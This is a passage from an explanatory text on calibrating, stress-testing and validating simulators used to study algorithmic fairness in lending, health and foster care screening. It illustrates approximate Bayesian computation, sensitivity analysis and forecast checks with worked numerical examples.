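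The length of a run can also change how much a decision-maker gives up to be fair. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) studies a decision-maker whose selections change the population over time. In the short term, fairness can require a large sacrifice even when the groups are almost identical, but over the long term, simple policies of investing in people can eliminate the disparity with little sacrifice. A trade-off curve from a short run could therefore overstate the sacrifice that fairness requires in the long term.

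MAFE's published experiments run for up to 400 steps in lending and 100 in health and education. Some measures mean little early in a run. MAFE's default rate, for example, divides defaults by loans that have ended, and a default can end a loan within months while a repaid loan runs its full term. Suppose everyone takes out a 36-month loan at the same time, and 5 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B default, all in the first year. After 24 months, every loan that has ended is a default, so both groups have a default rate of 100 per cent and the gap is zero. After 36 months, the other loans have been repaid and the gap is 15 percentage points.

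In Eutopia, the lender that aimed for equal true positive rates kept the wealth gap below $150,000 for the first 900 rounds. A study that stopped there would have missed most of the inequality. But a longer run is not necessarily more realistic, since by the end the average man had received 318 loans, far more than anyone takes out in a lifetime.

A fixed end date also leaves later decisions unexamined. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out that an algorithm could act fairly until the last decision that counts and unfairly afterwards. A researcher can check for this by running the trained policy well past the horizon used in training and measuring fairness separately over the later steps.

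## Setting unknown parameters and testing their influence

Many of the results so far depend on numbers that nobody has measured, including the constants that MAFE's builders set by hand. A builder who has records of the real system can instead calibrate the simulator, which means searching for values that make its output match those records. If the records don't determine a value, the builder can do a sensitivity analysis, running the simulator with several values to see whether the conclusion changes.

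### Matching a default rate

A small lending model shows how calibration works. Suppose 20 per cent of a bank's borrowers in group B default on their 12-month loans. In the model, every borrower has the same probability q of losing their job in any month, and anyone who loses their job defaults. The bank knows the default rate but not q.

The simplest method compares summary statistics, which are numbers that condense the records. Here the only one is the default rate.

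1. Choose several values of q and simulate 1,000 borrowers with each.
2. Calculate the default rate in each simulation.
3. Keep the value of q whose default rate is closest to 20 per cent.
4. Try values on either side of it, and stop when the match no longer improves.

When q is 1, 2 or 3 per cent, the expected default rates are about 11, 22 and 31 per cent. The best of these is 2 per cent, and a finer search leads to 1.84 per cent. This model is simple enough to solve directly, from

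1 − (1 − q)¹² = 0.2,

but a simulator in which thousands of people compete for loans has no such formula. Chance also affects the match. A run with 1,000 borrowers typically misses the expected rate by about 1.3 percentage points, so the builder should average several runs. With more than one statistic, the builder usually adds up the squared differences and looks for the smallest total.

This gives a single best value and no indication of how wrong it might be. Approximate Bayesian computation instead keeps every value whose simulated results come close enough to the records. It starts from a prior, which is the plausibility assigned to each value before anyone looks at the records. Suppose all values of q from 0 to 5 per cent are equally plausible.

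1. Draw a value of q at random from the prior.
2. Simulate 1,000 borrowers with it.
3. Keep the value if the simulated default rate is within a set tolerance of the real one, say 2 percentage points.
4. Repeat until there are enough values.

The first few draws might look like this:

| Draw | q | Simulated default rate | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 32.0% | No |
| 2 | 1.7% | 19.1% | Yes |
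| 3 | 0.6% | 6.8% | No |
| 4 | 2.1% | 21.4% | Yes |
| 5 | 2.2% | 23.6% | No |

Most of the surviving values lie between 1.6 and 2.1 per cent. Their distribution is called the posterior, and its width shows how much uncertainty remains. *Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off in choosing the tolerance: a smaller one gives a more accurate posterior but discards more runs. Here, a tolerance of 2 points keeps about one run in 12, and a tolerance of half a point keeps one in 50. The share of runs kept falls quickly as the number of unknown parameters grows. If the model had four, each tied to its own statistic in the same way, only about one run in 22,000 would match on all four at the 2-point tolerance.

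### Learning from every run

A newer method, neural posterior estimation, also uses the runs that fail to match. The builder draws parameters from the prior and runs the simulator as before, then trains a neural network on all the results. The network learns which parameter values are likely to have produced a given output. When the builder gives it the real records, it returns a posterior. If the bank's default rate is 17 per cent next year, the same network can return a new posterior without more runs.

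*Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* (2022) applied this method and a related one, neural ratio estimation, to economic simulations. *Simulation-based inference in agent-based models using spatio-temporal summary statistics* (Dignum, Choudhary and Lees, 2025) compared both with approximate Bayesian computation on Schelling's model of residential segregation. In that model, households move if the share of their neighbours from their own group is below a threshold, which is the unknown parameter. With the same number of simulation runs, the neural methods generally came closer to the true value.

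Running the simulator is the most time-consuming part. Deistler and colleagues report that most successful applications have needed at least a few thousand runs. In MAFE's loan environment, 10,000 full episodes would take about six days on one machine.

In *Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models*, Zhang, Li and Tang (2026) reduced the number of simulator runs by training another network to imitate summaries of the simulator's output. They tested the method on two versions of an asset-market model with four unknown parameters, whose posterior they could calculate almost exactly. With 1,000 real runs and 9,000 imitations, the average error was lower than that of a standard method with 10,000 real runs. The average computing time fell from 65 minutes to 10 for the first version and from 68 to 16 for the second, but the median error for the second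 version did not improve. The "observed" data also came from the model itself, so some set of parameter values was certain to fit. In a companion paper, *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (2026), they reused a trained network after the simulator or the data had changed. None of their four ways of adapting it was consistently the most accurate.

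There may be no value that fits real records. Suppose the builder of the small lending model assumes that q is at most 1 per cent. The expected default rate then cannot exceed about 11 per cent, so the real rate of 20 per cent is far above the simulated rates. Approximate Bayesian computation would keep no values, so the builder would at least notice the problem. A neural network would still return a posterior, but Deistler and colleagues warn that it can be spurious. They advise checking before training that the simulated outputs cover the real data. After training, the builder can rerun the simulator with values from the posterior and compare the results with the records.

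### Two explanations for the same default rate

A simulator can pass these checks and still mispredict the effect of a policy. In the lending model, people default because they lose their jobs. Another builder might assume that they default because the instalments are too high. Suppose each loan has 12 instalments of $300, and a borrower defaults if an instalment takes more than a certain share of their monthly income. If 20 per cent of group B earn less than $2,000 a month, setting that share at 15 per cent also gives the group a default rate of 20 per cent.

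The bank now considers spreading the same debt, without interest, over 16 instalments of $225. In the high-instalment model, only people who earn less than $1,500 would still default. If they make up 8 per cent of group B, the group's default rate falls from 20 to 8 per cent. In the job-loss model, smaller instalments don't help anyone, and more people lose their jobs during the four extra months, so the default rate rises to 26 per cent.

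The two models also produce different disparities. Suppose 10 per cent of group A currently default. In one model, calibration gives group A a separate job-loss rate. In the other, 10 per cent of group A earn less than $2,000 and 4 per cent earn less than $1,500.

| | Group A defaults | Group B defaults | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 instalments, either model | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| 16 instalments, job-loss model | 13% | 26% | 13 points |
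| 16 instalments, high-instalment model | 4% | 8% | 4 points |

More borrowers would not resolve this. The bank could measure both default rates perfectly, and each model would still reproduce them.

A single model can produce similar patterns under two values of a parameter, yet the same intervention can have different effects under each. In the version of Schelling's model that Dignum and colleagues used, households that want only 10 per cent of their neighbours to be like them are nearly all satisfied where they start, so the pattern stays random. Households that want 80 per cent can almost never find a suitable place, so they keep moving and the pattern stays close to random. In both cases, about half of the average household's neighbours belong to its own group. A campaign that made households 20 percentage points less demanding would change little in the first case. In the second, it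 would lower the demand to 60 per cent, at which the model becomes fully segregated.

### Data that would tell them apart

To tell the two cities apart, Dignum and colleagues measured segregation at five points in time and for five neighbourhood sizes. With all 25 measurements, the posterior concentrated around the right value. Using only the five times or only the five sizes often left both values possible. They suggest that the total number of moves might also have worked, because it is low in the first city and high in the second.

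The timing of defaults would help the bank in a similar way. In the job-loss model, about 11 per cent of group B have defaulted after six months, whereas in the high-instalment model all defaults occur when the first instalment is due. But a builder could make the high-instalment model fit later defaults by giving borrowers some savings. Employment records at the time of default would be harder to explain away. The bank could also compare default rates at different incomes, although people on low incomes may also be more likely to lose their jobs.

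The most useful data would come from borrowers who received different terms for reasons unrelated to their finances. If the bank once switched all new loans from 12 months to 16, it could compare people who borrowed just before and just after the change. The two models predict opposite results for this comparison.

A default rate also discards information that the bank may already have about each borrower. *Calibrating Agent-based Models to Microdata with Graph Neural Networks* (2022) covers cases where both the data and the simulator track individuals and their interactions over time. A builder who still needs to collect data can use the simulator to find out which data would be worth collecting. Ross, Baker and colleagues found that the usual experiment could not accurately identify the parameters of a model of migrating cells, then simulated other experiments and found designs that could.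 The bank could similarly generate artificial records from both lending models and check whether a proposed survey would distinguish the two models.

### How *FairSense* varies the assumptions

When better data are unavailable, sensitivity analysis can show which assumptions matter most. *FairSense* uses it to find the choices that most affect fairness over time in its simulations of lending, opioid scoring and policing, without trying to predict exact outcomes.

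The method begins with a list of possible values for each setting. Some settings describe the system, such as the lender's policy, and others describe its surroundings, such as how many points a borrower loses after a default. Because chance affects every run, the program repeats each combination of settings until the margin of error is below 5 per cent of the average result. This took about nine runs per combination in lending, 11 in opioid scoring and 22 in policing.

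Two scores measure how much unfairness grows during each run. One is the average gap minus the gap at the start, and the other is the largest gap minus the gap at the start. If the gap in approval rates is 2, 6, 10 and 6 percentage points in four successive steps, the average increase is 4 points and the maximum increase is 8. The average is suited to studying the general trend, and the maximum to avoiding even a brief period of severe unfairness. Neither score counts unfairness present at the start, so a lender with a constant gap of 20 points would score zero on both.

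The number of combinations grows quickly, so *FairSense* also tests a shortcut from software engineering called a covering array. It is a small selection of combinations in which every pair of values appears at least once. With three settings that each have two values, four runs are enough instead of eight:

| Run | Lender's policy | Gain after repayment | Loss after default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maximise profit | Small | Small |
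| 2 | Maximise profit | Large | Large |
| 3 | Equal opportunity | Small | Large |
| 4 | Equal opportunity | Large | Small |

Ten such settings can be tested with 12 combinations instead of 1,024. In the lending study, using 33 combinations instead of all 768 gave nearly the same ranking of influences and cut the computing time from 2.3 hours to six minutes. The time saved matters more in policing, where the full set took almost five days.

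The last step fits a regression to the scores. For two settings p₁ and p₂, it has the form

increase in unfairness = β₁p₁ + β₂p₂ + β₁₂p₁p₂ + error.

The last coefficient captures how the effect of one setting depends on the other. *FairSense* then calculates how much of the variation in the scores each term explains. Each system's score is the maximum increase in a different gap: the gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants, in average risk scores between men and women, or in police attention across districts.

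| System | Combinations | Runs | Most influential setting | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 768 | 6,844 | Whether the lender maximises profit or follows equal opportunity | 77% |
| Opioid risk scoring | 168 | 1,780 | Which of two types of machine-learning model produces the scores | 97% |
| Policing | 105 | 2,304 | Share of crimes discovered outside the predicted hotspots | 69% |

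In policing, unfairness grew less when police discovered more of the crime outside hotspots. This fits the feedback loop that Ensign and colleagues described.

A setting can account for a large share of the variance and still have a small effect. In opioid scoring, changing the type of model altered the rise in unfairness by only about one percentage point, but this accounted for 97 per cent of the variance because the other settings altered it even less. In lending, the choice of policy made a difference of about 2.5 points.

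A parameter's influence also depends on which outcome is measured. In this analysis, the number of points a borrower loses after a default accounted for just 1.4 per cent of the variance in approval rates. Liu and colleagues measured credit scores instead, and in their model the size of that loss can decide whether lending helps or harms a group.

### Why the shares depend on the chosen ranges

The analyst decides which settings to vary. In the policing study, *FairSense* used one prediction algorithm and always selected 50 hotspots. It varied only three settings, all describing the algorithm's surroundings. The study therefore could not identify the algorithm as the most influential setting, and it did not test whether a different algorithm would make policing fairer.

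The analyst also decides how far each setting varies. The policing study varied the share of crimes discovered outside hotspots from 20 to 50 per cent, in steps of 5 points. If a survey had already narrowed that range to between 30 and 40 per cent, the variance of the three remaining values would be a sixth of the variance of the original seven. Assuming a linear effect and no other changes, the setting's contribution would also fall to a sixth, and its share of the total would fall from 69 to about 27 per cent. The setting would matter less only because the analyst knew more about it, since police and residents would behave exactly as before.

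Each parameter's range should reflect how uncertain its value is. An analyst who has to guess the ranges can repeat the regression with wider and narrower ones. If the same parameter ranks first each time, the ranking is more credible than any particular percentage.

### A different assumption about effort

Varying a number within a fixed formula does not test whether the formula itself is right. *Equal Improvability* (2022) includes an experiment with two formulas. The paper proposes a fairness rule that requires the same proportion of rejected people in each group to be able to reach the classifier's acceptance threshold with limited effort.

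To test the rule over time, the paper simulates two groups whose scores follow bell curves. In every round, people below the threshold improve their scores and the classifier then adjusts. Those who just miss it try hardest, on the assumption that people lose motivation if they have far to go. In the main experiment, someone who falls short by a distance d improves by

1/(d + 0.25)².

In three of the four starting populations, demographic parity, the new rule, and two earlier rules based on effort (bounded effort and equal recourse) brought the two groups closer together than a classifier with no fairness rule did. The new rule did so fastest.

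An appendix replaces the formula with the natural logarithm of 1/(d + 0.2)², or with zero when that logarithm is negative. People then improve less, and anyone who misses by 0.8 or more does not improve.

| Distance below the threshold | Improvement, first formula | Improvement, second formula |
|---|---|---|
| Just below | 16 | 3.2 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

In this version, equal opportunity, bounded effort and equal recourse made the groups less alike in the long run, while the new rule still made them more alike. Bounded effort and equal recourse had both helped in most of the earlier tests.

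The starting population helps explain why the new rule did well, because it contains the kind of difference between groups that the rule directly targets. One group has an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, and the other has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A single threshold that accepted half of all people would be at 0.75. At that threshold, only 18 per cent of rejected people in the lower-scoring group would be close enough to improve, compared with 63 per cent in the other group.

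The change of formula may not be the only cause of the reversal. The appendix also raises the share of people who qualify from 20 to 50 per cent, uses a different starting population and changes the constant from 0.25 to 0.2. Running the old formula with the new population, and the new formula with the old one, would show how much each contributed.

Both formulas come from intuition about motivation, and neither is very realistic. Under the first, someone who barely misses the threshold improves by 16 points in one round, although that experiment's standard deviations are between 0.5 and 2. Both also make effort depend on the distance to the threshold, which suits a rule based on that distance. A harder test would include people who give up after any rejection or who improve at the same rate wherever they start.

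### Reporting a range

The bank in the lending example has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it doesn't know why people default. If it trusted the job-loss model, it could run the longer loan with each value of q kept after calibration. The predicted default rate for group B would be between 23 and 29 per cent. This range covers only the uncertainty about q, not the uncertainty about why people default. The high-instalment model fits the same records but predicts a rate of 8 per cent.

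A better report would include the two models and mixtures of them. Suppose some borrowers default at once because their instalments are too high, and the others default only if they lose their jobs. The mixtures below all reproduce today's default rate of 20 per cent. They assume, as before, that the longer loan prevents default for three out of five people whose instalments are too high.

| Share of today's defaults due to high instalments | Default rate with the longer loan |
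|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| A quarter | 22% |
| Half | 18% |
| Three quarters | 13% |
| All | 8% |

The bank can then report that the longer loan would give group B a default rate of between 8 and 26 per cent, and that it lowers defaults only if high instalments cause more than about 38 per cent of them. The 38 per cent threshold is more useful than the middle of the range because it shows that the decision depends on the share of defaults that high instalments cause. The bank should report the gap between the groups in the same way, which ranges from 4 to 13 points in the two pure models.

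The bank still has to decide whether to offer the longer loan. Deistler and colleagues describe the standard approach, which averages each option's loss over all parameter values, weighted by their probability, and chooses the option with the lowest average. If the bank considered the two pure models equally likely, the longer loan would give an average default rate of 17 per cent, so the bank would offer it. It would also accept an even chance of making group B worse off, which the average alone does not show.

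The bank may be able to avoid that gamble cheaply by contacting 100 defaulters in group B. If 60 of them still had their jobs when they stopped paying, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, and the true share would almost certainly be above 38 per cent. The longer loan would then be the better choice, provided that those 60 defaulted because of their instalments rather than something neither model includes, such as illness or divorce.

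## Validating a simulator

Validation tests whether a simulator is accurate enough for the question it is used to answer, and some tests establish far more than others. A match with existing records is weak evidence that a simulator can predict the effects of a new policy. The job-loss and high-instalment models both matched the bank's default rate but made different predictions about whether a longer loan would help.

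### Checking the code

A builder first has to check that the program does what it is supposed to do, which modellers call verification. Suppose a lending simulator should add 1 per cent interest a month, but a misplaced line adds it only in months when the borrower pays. People who fall behind then owe too little, so a group with many late payers looks better off than it should. The builder can find this mistake without data from a real bank by simulating a borrower who takes out a $1,000 loan and never pays. The balance should be $1,010 after one month and $1,020.10 after two.

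Other checks use cases where the answer is obvious. A simulated bank that approves no loans should have no defaults. If two groups start out identical and no rule depends on group membership, the average gap between them over many runs should be close to zero. These checks are meant to catch software bugs. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) write in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* that researchers could almost never replicate older agent-based models, and that some published findings came from such bugs.

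Replication requires a complete description of the model, and the ODD protocol (overview, design concepts and details), developed by ecologists, is a standard format for writing one. The overview gives the model's purpose, the people and institutions in it, and the order of events in each step. The design concepts include what each person can observe and where chance enters. The details include the starting population, the input data and every formula. A second programmer can then rebuild the model from the text and compare the results, which would expose errors such as the apparent misprint in MAFE's formula for public health spending.

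### Accurate enough for what

Larooij and Törnberg judge models by operational validity, a standard they take from the simulation researcher Robert Sargent. A model meets it if its output is accurate enough for its intended purpose, under the conditions in which people intend to use it. A lending simulator could meet this standard for predicting next year's total number of defaults but not for predicting the gap between two groups.

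Larooij and Törnberg also distinguish external tests, which compare the model with outside data or judgements, from internal tests, which examine only the model's own behaviour. Sensitivity analysis is an internal test, and they regard it as closer to verification because a model can produce stable results and still be wrong.

External tests fall into a rough order of strength:

| Test | Example for a lending simulator | What success establishes |
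|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | Loan officers find the simulated borrowers' histories plausible | The model has no mistake obvious to them |
| Known patterns | Simulated defaults vary with income and loan age as real ones do | The model's explanation is possible, and some rival explanations are not |
| Forecast of unseen data | A model calibrated on earlier years predicts each group's defaults in the next | The model works while policy and conditions stay much the same |
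| Forecast of an intervention | The model predicts how each group's defaults change after the bank adopts a new rule | The model can predict the effect of that kind of change |

### Expert judgement

Experts notice things that a builder has no reason to question. A doctor would probably object that an uninsured person with a middling health score falls ill about every seven weeks in MAFE, and a loan officer would object to a FICO score of 900. But experts are better at spotting an impossible value than at telling whether an effect is twice as large as it should be. They may also disagree with each other. Lazri and colleagues expect this because people care about different aspects of realism, so they document MAFE's rules and let users change them.

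Subjective judgement is least reliable when language models simulate the people. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 such simulations and found that 15 relied entirely on subjective assessments and 22 used them as the main form of validation. Some researchers had a language model make the assessments. People without training struggle to distinguish AI-written text from human writing, so a simulated person can seem believable while behaving unlike a real one. In a test of a lending policy, for example, a convincing letter from a refused applicant is not evidence that the simulation correctly predicts how many refused applicants will apply again.

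Larooij and Törnberg therefore set three minimum conditions. The test must concern the outcome or mechanism that the model is meant to inform. It must use human data or an experiment registered in advance. The result must also hold over several runs and, where feasible, under different settings.

Most of the 35 studies failed the last condition because they ran the simulation only once. Larooij and Törnberg blame the cost of language models, but their own example suggests this is a weak excuse. A simulation of 100 people, each with ten interactions in each of 100 steps, takes 100,000 queries. With the cheapest OpenAI model in June 2025, that cost about $5, so ten runs would have cost about $50. Testing ten values of each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, would have cost about $5,000. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026)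 makes a similar demand.

### Several patterns at once

Many models can reproduce one known pattern, but fewer can reproduce several. In *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (2005), Grimm, Revilla and colleagues turned this idea into a general strategy for designing and testing models. According to the University of Twente's *Pattern-Oriented Modelling (POM)*, the builder chooses a structure that suits the model's purpose, identifies patterns that characterise the real system, and then sets criteria for judging whether the model reproduces them. The strategy came from ecology, but *The world is not enough* (2005), a press release from Grimm's research centre, UFZ, also recommends it for financial markets and town planning.

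Suppose more people die each year in region B than in region A, which has the same population. A builder has three candidate explanations. Fewer people in B may have insurance, which makes them more likely to fall ill. The region may have too few hospital beds, so that more of its patients die. Or its residents may have poorer health to begin with, and so fall ill more often. If each explanation is the only difference between the regions, and illness is equally deadly for everyone who gets a bed, the three models predict these patterns:

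| Pattern | Less insurance | Fewer beds | Poorer health |
|---|---|---|---|
| More deaths per resident in B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More deaths per illness in B | No | Yes | No |
| More deaths in B even among insured people | No | Yes | Yes |

All three models reproduce the first pattern. If hospital records show that an illness is equally deadly in both regions, the builder can rule out the bed shortage. If insured people also die more often in B, poorer health is the only explanation left. None of these observations is precise, but together they eliminate two of the three models. Because the builder has used them to choose the model, the builder needs other patterns to test it.

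Using a language model complicates this test because the model's training data may describe the pattern. If simulated social media users form echo chambers, the cause may be the rules of the simulated platform or the published research in the training data. Comparing a simulator with an earlier one has a similar weakness. Larooij and Törnberg point out that the result depends on how well the earlier one was validated.

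### MAFE's fixed-intervention experiments

Lazri and colleagues tested MAFE by applying one intervention at a time while everything else followed fixed rules. In the health environment, providing more hospital beds, insuring everyone and allowing unlimited public health investment each lowered mortality. In the loan environment, 20 per cent debt relief raised borrowers' qualification scores. In the education environment, unlimited investment in pre-university education, full scholarships and mentoring each raised graduation rates. Unlimited diversity incentives for the employer in that environment benefited workers from disadvantaged groups.

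Lazri and colleagues ran each environment with and without the intervention from the same random seed, and repeated this for five seeds, so chance was less likely to explain any difference in the results. Because no decision-maker was learning, they could also attribute the difference to the intervention. This design is good for finding mistakes in the code. If more beds had raised mortality, for example, they would have known that something was wrong.

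The MAFE paper describes these experiments as validation and concludes that MAFE has "meaningful, well-calibrated dynamics". The experiments don't show that the dynamics are well calibrated. The insurance experiment, for example, confirms that the program follows the builders' rule, but it doesn't test whether the size of the effect is realistic. If the builders had set the extra risk for uninsured people at 0.1 instead of 0.4, the experiment would still have succeeded, though illness would have fallen only a quarter as much.

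Most of the experiments also measured outcomes for the whole population. Lazri and colleagues reasonably infer that an algorithm could reduce disparities by directing the same interventions at particular groups, but an intervention that helps everyone can still widen a gap. For example, if mortality falls from 10 to 6 per cent in one region and from 14 to 12 per cent in another, the gap grows from 4 to 6 percentage points.

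On the scale above, MAFE has data-based starting populations but no published test of its outcomes against real patterns, forecasts or interventions. To compare its mortality gap with real figures, a user would first have to undo the resampling that widened the differences between regions. Lazri and colleagues themselves call for validation in each domain before anyone applies MAFE's results.

### Forecasting foster care in New York

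Du, Ionescu and colleagues (2022) went further in *A Data-Driven Simulation of the New York State Foster Care System*, using their simulation to forecast a year of data they had held back. They wanted to know what would happen if an algorithm decided which reports of child abuse or neglect the state should investigate. They judged the algorithm on racial equity and on keeping children out of care, a goal that a 2018 federal law encourages states to pursue.

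A child's path into care has several stages. Someone reports a concern to child protective services, and a staff member either dismisses the report or screens it in for investigation. A caseworker then decides whether the evidence supports, or substantiates, the concern. If it does, a judge usually decides whether to remove the child from home. Du and colleagues had federal records for 2000 to 2017, but these cover only children who entered care. They studied only Black and white children because data on other groups were too sparse.

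Du and colleagues found two kinds of stay in care, short and long. Among white children who entered care at age ten, the median short stay was 10 days and the median long stay was 680 days. For Black children of that age, the medians were 9 and 804 days. Long stays were longer for Black children at every age, a difference the researchers link to barriers such as poverty and unequal access to support services.

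The model estimates how many children enter care each month by adding random changes to the previous month's number. The size of these changes comes from past records, separately for each race and age. It then calculates the number in care as

children in care = sum over earlier months of (children admitted × share still in care).

If 100 children entered care in each of the past three months, and 90, 85 and 82 per cent are still in care after one, two and three months, these admissions contribute 90 + 85 + 82 = 257 children to the total.

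Du and colleagues used this model to forecast each month of the 2018 fiscal year. The correlation between the simulated and real numbers was 0.98 for both Black children and white children. It was 0.78 for the share of children in care who were Black. They conclude that the model is a reliable starting point for studying interventions.

### High correlations and wrong numbers

A correlation of 1 means that the real numbers equal a + b × the simulated numbers, for some constants a and b, with b above zero. It does not require a to be 0 or b to be 1, so the simulated numbers can be far too high or low. In this invented example, the correlation is exactly 1 for both groups:

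| Month | Black children, real | Black children, simulated | White children, real | White children, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 4,900 | 3,800 | 3,950 | 4,950 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 3,600 | 3,900 | 4,900 |

About 55 per cent of the children in care are Black, but in the simulation the figure falls from 44 to 42 per cent, so Black children are wrongly shown as the smaller group. The correlation between the real and simulated Black shares is still above 0.99, because both decline steadily.

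Du and colleagues plot their forecasts beside the real numbers and describe the two as in line, but they don't report the size of the errors. The average error in the number of children from each group, and in the Black share, would be more informative than the correlations. The correlation for the Black share, which is the most relevant to racial equity, is the lowest of the three at 0.78. Its square is 0.61, so even the best linear fit based on the simulated share leaves 39 per cent of the monthly variation in the real share unexplained.

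A forecast of this kind also starts with an advantage. Long stays typically last about two years, so many of the children in care during 2018 had entered before the forecast began. If the total was already falling, almost any forecast that continued the fall would correlate highly with the actual total. Comparing the model's errors with those of a simple rule, such as extending the previous year's trend, would show how much the model adds.

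### What the forecast could not test

The simulated algorithm is modeled on a tool that Chouldechova and others built to help staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screen reports. The real tool advises staff, but the simulated algorithm makes every screening decision alone. Du and colleagues give each child a profile of two random numbers, which tend to be higher for children who would have long stays. They train the algorithm to distinguish children who entered care from children who were reported but did not enter care. They then vary how well the profiles distinguish long stays from short ones.

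In every version, the algorithm increased the number of children in care, and the increase was largest when the two kinds of stay were easiest to tell apart. Better prediction therefore moved the system further from the federal goal. It also widened the racial gap in long stays.

To obtain this result, Du and colleagues needed to know how many reports staff had dismissed, which the federal records don't show. They assumed that staff screen in 70 per cent of reports about children who would have long stays, and that caseworkers substantiate 70 per cent of those. For short stays, both rates were normally 10 per cent. The model treats every substantiated case as an admission, so it works backwards from admissions:

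reports = admissions ÷ (screening rate × substantiation rate).

Suppose the records show 49 long-stay and 10 short-stay admissions. The formula gives 49 ÷ 0.49 = 100 long-stay reports and 10 ÷ 0.01 = 1,000 short-stay reports. If the profiles separate the two kinds perfectly, the algorithm learns to screen in all 100 long-stay reports and no short-stay reports. Caseworkers substantiate 70 of the 100, so long-stay admissions rise from 49 to 70. Losing the ten short-stay admissions has little effect on the number in care because each lasts only days.

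The size of this increase depends on the assumed screening rate. If staff already screened in 95 per cent of long-stay reports, the algorithm could add very few:

| | Staff screen in 70% | Staff screen in 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Long-stay admissions in the records | 49 | 49 |
| Reports implied by the formula | 100 | 74 |
| Screened in by staff | 70 | 70 |
| Screened in by the algorithm | 100 | 74 |
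| Admissions with the algorithm | 70 | 52 |
| Increase in admissions | 43% | 5% |

The forecast for 2018 would be the same in both columns because it uses the 49 recorded admissions and past lengths of stay, but not the screening rate. Even if every forecast had been exactly the right number of children, that would have given no reason to prefer 70 per cent to 95.

Du and colleagues varied some of the untested assumptions. They lowered the screening rate for short-stay Black children from 10 to 8 and 6 per cent, to represent people reporting Black families with too little cause. At 6 per cent, ten admissions imply 1,667 reports instead of 1,000, so the algorithm has more chances to screen in a Black child by mistake. The lower rates raised the number of short stays and widened the racial gap. They kept the long-stay screening rate at 70 per cent throughout, although it strongly influences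 the main result.

The model also assumes that caseworkers would substantiate the extra reports as often as the old ones, though Du and colleagues acknowledge that a higher screening rate could lower this share. If caseworkers substantiated only 20 per cent of the 30 extra reports in the first column, admissions would rise to 55 instead of 70. Du and colleagues also left the algorithm's decision threshold at its default, although an agency could choose a stricter one. They present the model as a starting point for debate, and it does identify a real danger that an algorithm that gets better at finding the children whom the present system would take into care may increase the number taken.

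### Whether a what-if analysis needs validation

*FairSense* does not test its simulations against the real world. It describes them as a "what-if" analysis and argues that full validation would mean deploying a system under every combination of settings, which would be extremely difficult and ethically questionable. *Fair ranking* (Patro, Porcaro and colleagues, 2022) similarly argues that simulations of ranking and recommendation systems can reveal likely risks in time for designers to respond, even though the results may not mirror real effects.

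This defence works for claims about what could happen. The growing wealth gap in Eutopia, for example, gives a bank that equalises approval rates a reason to monitor its borrowers' wealth. A single example can also refute the claim that a fairness criterion always helps.

But *FairSense* is also meant to show developers what they can safely neglect. Its lending study finds ten of the 15 regression terms largely negligible. That conclusion applies to a real bank only if the simulator includes everything important and represents it roughly correctly. Using a simulator to decide what to ignore therefore requires more validation than using it to list risks.

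*FairSense* also sets the standard for validation too high. Researchers can check one part of a lending model without deploying every possible lending policy. The study tries losses of 16 to 40 points for a default and gains of 8 to 20 for a repayment. A credit bureau could compare these with its records without any bank changing its policy. *FairSense* suggests monitoring a system after deployment and correcting the model if the observations disagree with it. This is sensible, but by then the system is already making decisions about people, so checks that need only existing records should come first.

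### A procedure for a team with little data

Suppose a county has three years of foster care records and is considering a screening algorithm. It would reject the algorithm if long-stay admissions rose by more than 10 per cent. A small team could validate its simulator as follows:

1. Write down that question and limit before building anything, because they determine how accurate the simulator has to be.
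2. Describe the model in the ODD format and test the code on cases with known answers. Ask someone else to rebuild at least one part from the description.
3. Show the assumptions to caseworkers and to families with experience of the system before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, people may judge the assumptions by whether they like the outcome.
4. Calibrate the model on the first two years. Decide in advance what error in the third year would count as failure, both for each group's numbers and for the gap between them.
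5. Forecast the third year over many runs, and compare the errors with those of a simple trend.
6. List every assumption that the forecast did not test. Vary each one to see whether the predicted increase crosses the 10 per cent limit.
7. Collect new data on the assumption most likely to change the decision.
8. Report the strongest test that each conclusion has passed. A successful forecast of total numbers should not lend its credibility to a claim about the algorithm.

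With the numbers from the New York example, the sixth step would lead the team to the long-stay screening rate. The predicted increase stays below 10 per cent only if staff already screen in at least 91 per cent of long-stay reports. The team can't look this rate up, even in the county's own files, because children have no length of stay if staff dismissed their reports. The overall screening rate doesn't help either, because it is almost the same whether the long-stay rate is 70 per cent (170 of 1,100 reports screened in, or 15.5 per cent) or 95 per cent (170 of 1,074, or 15.8 per cent).

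The dismissed reports are more informative. If staff screen in 70 per cent of long-stay reports, 30 of the 930 reports they dismiss are long-stay. If they screen in 95 per cent, about four of the 904 they dismiss are. Experienced caseworkers could read a random sample of 500 dismissed reports and pick out those that resemble past long-stay cases. They should find about 16 in the first situation and two in the second. The team would first need to test these reviewers on old cases with the outcomes hidden.

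At the county's limit of 10 per cent, the expected number is about four. Finding 16 would be strong evidence against using the algorithm in this form. If the team found only two, it would have to read more files before approving the algorithm, because chance would produce two or fewer about a quarter of the time even if the true increase were exactly at the limit.

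## Whether simulated results hold in the real system

The strongest test of a simulator is to forecast the effect of a new rule and compare the forecast with what happens after an institution adopts it. Such tests are rare in fairness research, but organ transplantation in the United States allows them. More patients need organs than there are donors, so a national rule determines who is offered each organ. Officials simulate changes to the rule before adopting them, and the forecasts can later be checked against national records of who received a transplant and who died waiting.

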